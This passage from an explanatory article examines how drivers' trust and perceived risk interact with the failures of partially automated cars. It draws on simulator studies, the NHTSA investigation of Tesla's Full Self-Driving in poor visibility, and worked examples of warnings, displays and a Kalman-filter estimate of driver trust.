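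Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a car covers 100,000 kilometres, and its automation fails ten times per 1,000 kilometres in fog or low sun but only once per 10,000 kilometres otherwise. The driver watches the road 90 per cent of the time in fog and half the time elsewhere:

| | Distance | Failures | Failures while the driver isn't watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fog** | 5,000 km | 50 | 5 |
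| **Low sun** | 5,000 km | 50 | 25 |
| **Clear road** | 90,000 km | 9 | 4.5 |

The automation is equally bad in fog and in low sun, but the driver misses five times as many failures in low sun.

### Do drivers worry about the right things?

Drivers' worries only partly match the automation's weaknesses, judging by the 59 studies in the Department for Transport's review. On real roads and in simulators, drivers trusted Level 2 automation less in rain, when merging and when the vehicle ahead braked hard. In an Australian study by Wilson and colleagues, drivers switched the automation off in such situations because they had little trust in it. In a German study by Buchner and colleagues, trust rose during drives on rural roads and fell during drives in town. All of the situations where trust was lower are harder for human drivers too, so people may have been judging the car by what they find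 difficult themselves.

Experience can correct some of this. Walker and colleagues found that after driving a Level 2 car on real roads, people trusted it less to handle rain, darkness or a deer in the road, although they hadn't encountered all of these on the drive. They seem to have worked out the car's general limits from what they did encounter.

Yet bad conditions don't always deter drivers from using automation. Kim and colleagues, also cited in the review, found people using Level 2 automation in rain and fog and on residential streets, where it wasn't designed to work. Such misuse, together with behaviour like using a phone, accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the safety-critical events they studied.

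These studies show where drivers trust the automation and where they use it. To find the dangerous scenes, researchers would also have to compare how risky each stretch of road feels with how often the automation fails there.

### Missed red lights and a missed stop sign

Drivers can overlook a failure even after a warning that one might happen, as de Winter, Stanton and colleagues found in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (2016). Their 24 participants read that the automation could fail at any time, then drove through a simulated town with 12 traffic lights. On the way to two of the red lights, the car slowed to 11 km/h and the automation switched off without alerting the driver, 12 to 20 metres before the junction. At that speed, the driver had roughly four to six and a half seconds to brake.

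Ten of the 24 drivers ran at least one red light when the automation drove only around junctions, and eight did when it drove the whole way. Only four did in the fully manual session, even though drivers had to stop for every red light themselves.

Once in each session, a pedestrian or dog walked into the road, and the automation gave no warning then either. Yet the same people had only one collision in 96 encounters, on a stretch where the driver was in full control.

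Perceived risk may explain the difference, since a person stepping into the road looks dangerous and rolling towards a red light at jogging pace doesn't. But the failure at the lights was also harder to recognise, because a car that was working properly also slowed before a red light and crept forward at 3 km/h without quite stopping. Drivers also couldn't override the automation while it was on, so some may have learned that braking did nothing. The researchers measured workload rather than perceived risk, so they can't separate these explanations.

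In another simulator, 24 people made six drives along a suburban street in a car that stopped at every stop sign. On the next drive, the car drove past one without stopping. Of the 23 drivers in the analysis, 18 braked before the stop line, and the other five braked too late or not at all. The second group had reported more trust in the car during the reliable drives, averaging 2.42 against 1.68 (*p* = 0.017, after removing one outlier).

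However, the experimenters had told everyone that the car was fully self-driving and would stop at junctions. The pedals didn't control it, and drivers pressed them only to signal that it was going too fast or too slowly. Drivers who responded late may have believed the instructions. The analysis also identified a group of eight drivers, most of them late, in which earlier use of the brake pedal explained 92 per cent of the variation in response time. That figure is probably much too high, because the method puts drivers in whichever group's line fits them best.

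### Feeling alert and reacting late

Drivers may also misjudge how ready they are to react. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment by Nasser, Morrison and others at Macquarie University in Sydney. Participants covered about six kilometres in a simulator, either driving themselves or using automation. Those using automation rated their awareness of the situation higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both when there was a clue beforehand, such as a car with its indicator on, and when a pedestrian suddenly came out from behind a sign.

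Perhaps the drive felt easy because people had less to do, and they took this to mean they had the situation under control. If so, automation makes a scene feel calmer than it is. Asking drivers whether they are ready to take over won't help much, because those who have stopped paying attention may sincerely answer yes.

Nasser's worst-case example is a fatal Tesla crash in the United States in 2016. Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, had been on for 37 minutes, and the driver had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. When a truck crossed the road ahead, neither the automation nor the driver responded.

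### The investigation into Tesla's cameras

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility since October 2024, starting with four crashes. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking at six others that might be related, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

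Since 2021 Tesla has been moving its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone, with software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see properly. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

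Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Because of gaps in how Tesla labelled its data, NHTSA suspects there were more crashes than it knows about.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to intervene. A driver can see glare without knowing how it affects a camera. NHTSA's account fits the dangerous combination of a calm driver and a failing car, but the agency doesn't report how risky the road felt to the drivers.

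In the letter, NHTSA asks about two decisions that could have made drivers less likely to notice that the car's vision was degraded. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers who aren't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla, when it reduced false detections of poor visibility, accepted that the system would miss more real cases.

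It also lists public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asks whether they overstate what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that the software "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to feel at risk in snow or fog.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. The investigation, which now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). A crash on 13 October prompted the article. A Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure and would have alarmed almost anyone who was looking. The driver reportedly told investigators about being asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but they hadn't confirmed this. If the driver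 was asleep, the visible danger couldn't have served as a warning.

### Keeping the automation off where it doesn't work

The most direct remedy is to stop drivers from using the automation in conditions it can't handle, as Mercedes did with Drive Pilot. A lockout doesn't depend on whether the driver feels any danger, and it would prevent some of the misuse that Kim and colleagues found, though not the phone use.

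A strict lockout has three drawbacks. First, it makes the product much less useful, which may partly explain why so few people wanted to pay for Level 3. Second, if fog comes down while the automation is on, the lockout hands the car back to someone who may be reading messages, at the moment when driving by hand is hardest. Third, it can take away help the driver needs. In the earlier example, the best choice in fog was to leave the automation on and watch the road.

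Drivers may also dislike automation that switches on and off. In the experiment by de Winter and colleagues, 18 of the 24 participants made negative comments about the version that drove only around junctions, and only one called it helpful. Participants also found it more frustrating than driving by hand. But that version failed at two junctions and didn't show clearly whether it was on, so a reliable system with a clear display might annoy people less.

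### Warning drivers before a difficult stretch

A car can instead leave the automation on and tell the driver when to pay more attention. Two Japanese simulator studies in the Department for Transport's review suggest that advance information also changes how drivers react to failures. Drivers who had received detailed information about failures in conditions the automation wasn't designed for lost less trust after such a failure. The information made no such difference after a malfunction, which nobody could have predicted. We would expect this pattern, since sensible drivers learn little from a failure they already knew was possible.

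Trust is a poor measure of whether a warning works. In Mishler's experiment, a request to take over reduced trust as much as a silent failure did, but almost everyone who heard the request avoided the crash.

The bigger difficulty is that the car has to recognise the difficult stretch. As de Winter and colleagues point out, a real car can't warn of something that its sensors don't detect. Suppose the car in the invented example warns its driver about low sun, and each warning raises watching from 50 to 90 per cent of the time. These are the failures that would still happen while the driver wasn't watching:

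| | Fog | Low sun | Clear road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No warnings** | 5 | 25 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| **Warnings on every low-sun stretch** | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| **Warnings on half of them** | 5 | 15 | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| **Warnings on half, and drivers relax when there is none** | 5 | 20 | 6.3 | 31.3 |

In the last row, drivers have come to assume that all is well when there is no warning, so they watch only 30 per cent of the time then. This removes about two-thirds of the benefit. Misses cause the same problem in any alarm system. If drivers relaxed a little more, a warning that catches half the dangerous stretches could even do harm.

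Engineers can partly get around the problem by using information that doesn't come from the cameras. The position of the sun is predictable, maps show which roads point towards it, and a manufacturer can record where its cars have failed. A car that used these sources could warn of glare without having to detect that its cameras were blinded. It would also give some false alarms, for instance on cloudy evenings, which would make drivers take the warnings less seriously.

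### Showing drivers how well the system is coping

Unlike a warning, which is either on or off, a display can show continuously how well the automation is working. Nasser and his colleagues, who reviewed earlier research on drivers' understanding of automation, favour this approach. Downes quotes Nasser as recommending continuous, easily understood feedback about the system's status and limits. Nasser doubts that it is realistic to expect car buyers to take a training course.

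Knowing the automation's limits in general doesn't seem to be enough to make drivers use it properly. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving. Some correctly understood what the automation could and couldn't do but still misused it. Tesla had even warned users of the test version by email that it could do the wrong thing at the worst time. Most interviewees came from social media groups for enthusiasts, who may be more relaxed about the technology than other owners. Still, a display, unlike an email, could remind drivers of a limit when it matters.

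But drivers struggle with much simpler displays. According to the Department for Transport's review, Landry and colleagues surveyed 838 Volvo drivers and found that many couldn't tell the icon for "available but not active" from the one for "active but not currently intervening". If drivers can't tell whether the automation is on, they may not understand a bar that shows it is 70 per cent confident. They also have to take their eyes off the road to read it, unless the car uses sound or vibration as well.

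The display is also only as accurate as the system's estimate of its own reliability. If the cameras fail to detect the vehicle ahead, the software may report high confidence that the road is empty. The display then makes things worse by further reassuring a driver who is already calm.

### Estimating trust in real time

The right message depends on how much the driver trusts the car. A driver who trusts it too much needs a reminder to look up, while one who trusts it too little may need an explanation of what the car is doing. Azevedo Sa's Michigan doctoral thesis, *Improving Collaboration Between Drivers and Automated Vehicles with Trust Processing Methods*, proposes one method for estimating a driver's trust in real time and another for adjusting that trust when it doesn't match what the car can do.

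A Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking something that can't be measured directly, shows how an estimator of this kind can work. It predicts the driver's trust from what has just happened, then corrects the prediction using what the driver does. Here is one round with invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

1. The last estimate of the driver's trust was 70.
2. The car misses a stopped vehicle. Earlier experiments suggest that a miss lowers trust by 15 points on average, so the prediction is now 55, with a typical error of 10 points.
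3. In clear weather, drivers watch the road for (80 − trust) per cent of the time. At a trust of 55, this driver should be watching 25 per cent of the time.
4. A camera inside the car finds that the driver is watching 35 per cent of the time. Gaze alone would therefore put trust at 80 − 35 = 45, also with a typical error of 10 points.
5. The filter combines the two numbers:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (trust according to gaze − prediction)

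Here *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the squared error of the prediction and *R* is the squared error of the gaze measurement. Both are 100, so *K* is 0.5 and the new estimate is 55 + 0.5 × (45 − 55) = 50. Its typical error is about 7 points, compared with 10 for the prediction or the measurement alone.

6. The car compares this estimate with how well the automation can handle the road ahead. If trust is too high for the conditions, it asks the driver to watch the road. If trust is too low, it explains what it is doing.

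If risk changes the link between trust and behaviour, the car can misjudge a driver's trust. In the Michigan fog experiment, trust had less influence on watching in fog than in clear air. Suppose that in fog drivers watch for (70 − 0.4 × trust) per cent of the time. A driver whose trust is 55 then watches 48 per cent of the time. If the filter still uses the clear-weather formula, it calculates a trust of 80 − 48 = 32 and lowers its estimate from 55 to 43.5. The car might then reassure a driver in fog whose trust hasn't fallen.

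Using the right formula for fog removes this mistake but doesn't make gaze more informative. In fog, a 10-point error in watching corresponds to a 25-point error in trust, so *K* falls to 100/(100 + 625), or about 0.14. The typical error of the combined estimate is 9.3 points, hardly better than the prediction without gaze. Designers could add other signals, such as whether the driver switches the automation off, though fog may also change how those relate to trust.

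The last step compares the driver's trust with how well the automation can handle the road ahead. Even if the car estimates trust perfectly, it can misjudge the automation's ability, as Tesla's software did in glare and dust. Estimating trust also requires the car to observe its driver constantly. The Department for Transport's review urges regulators to protect this data, partly because drivers worry about its effect on their insurance premiums.

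### Should the car make drivers feel more at risk?

All of these messages are meant to make drivers more careful where they need to be. Making drivers more afraid of the automation in general would be a cruder approach. It might well increase monitoring, but it could also make people switch off automation that was helping them.

In Ebinger and colleagues' high-risk drive, people watched the road more and also took over more often. In an earlier on-road study by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers who trusted the automation less also used it less. The researchers suggested that this pattern can reinforce itself, because people who avoid the automation never see it work well. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker argue that people who feel too safe are likely to misuse the automation, while people who feel unsafe may stop using it.

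Switching off the automation is sometimes safer, such as when low sun has blinded the cameras but the driver can still see well.

General warnings may also lose their effect. In the video experiment, the alarming message no longer affected trust once people had seen the car drive. The invented example suggests why the same might happen on the road. In that example, a warning frightening enough to make drivers watch 90 per cent of the time everywhere would cut unwatched failures from 34.5 to 10.9, while one limited to low sun would cut them to 14.5.

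The general warning prevents slightly more, but it requires drivers to watch for an extra 38,000 kilometres, compared with 2,000 for the specific warning. Level 2 drivers are supposed to watch all the time, but many don't. On the clear road, they would encounter one failure every 10,000 kilometres, and most would probably stop believing the warning long before then.
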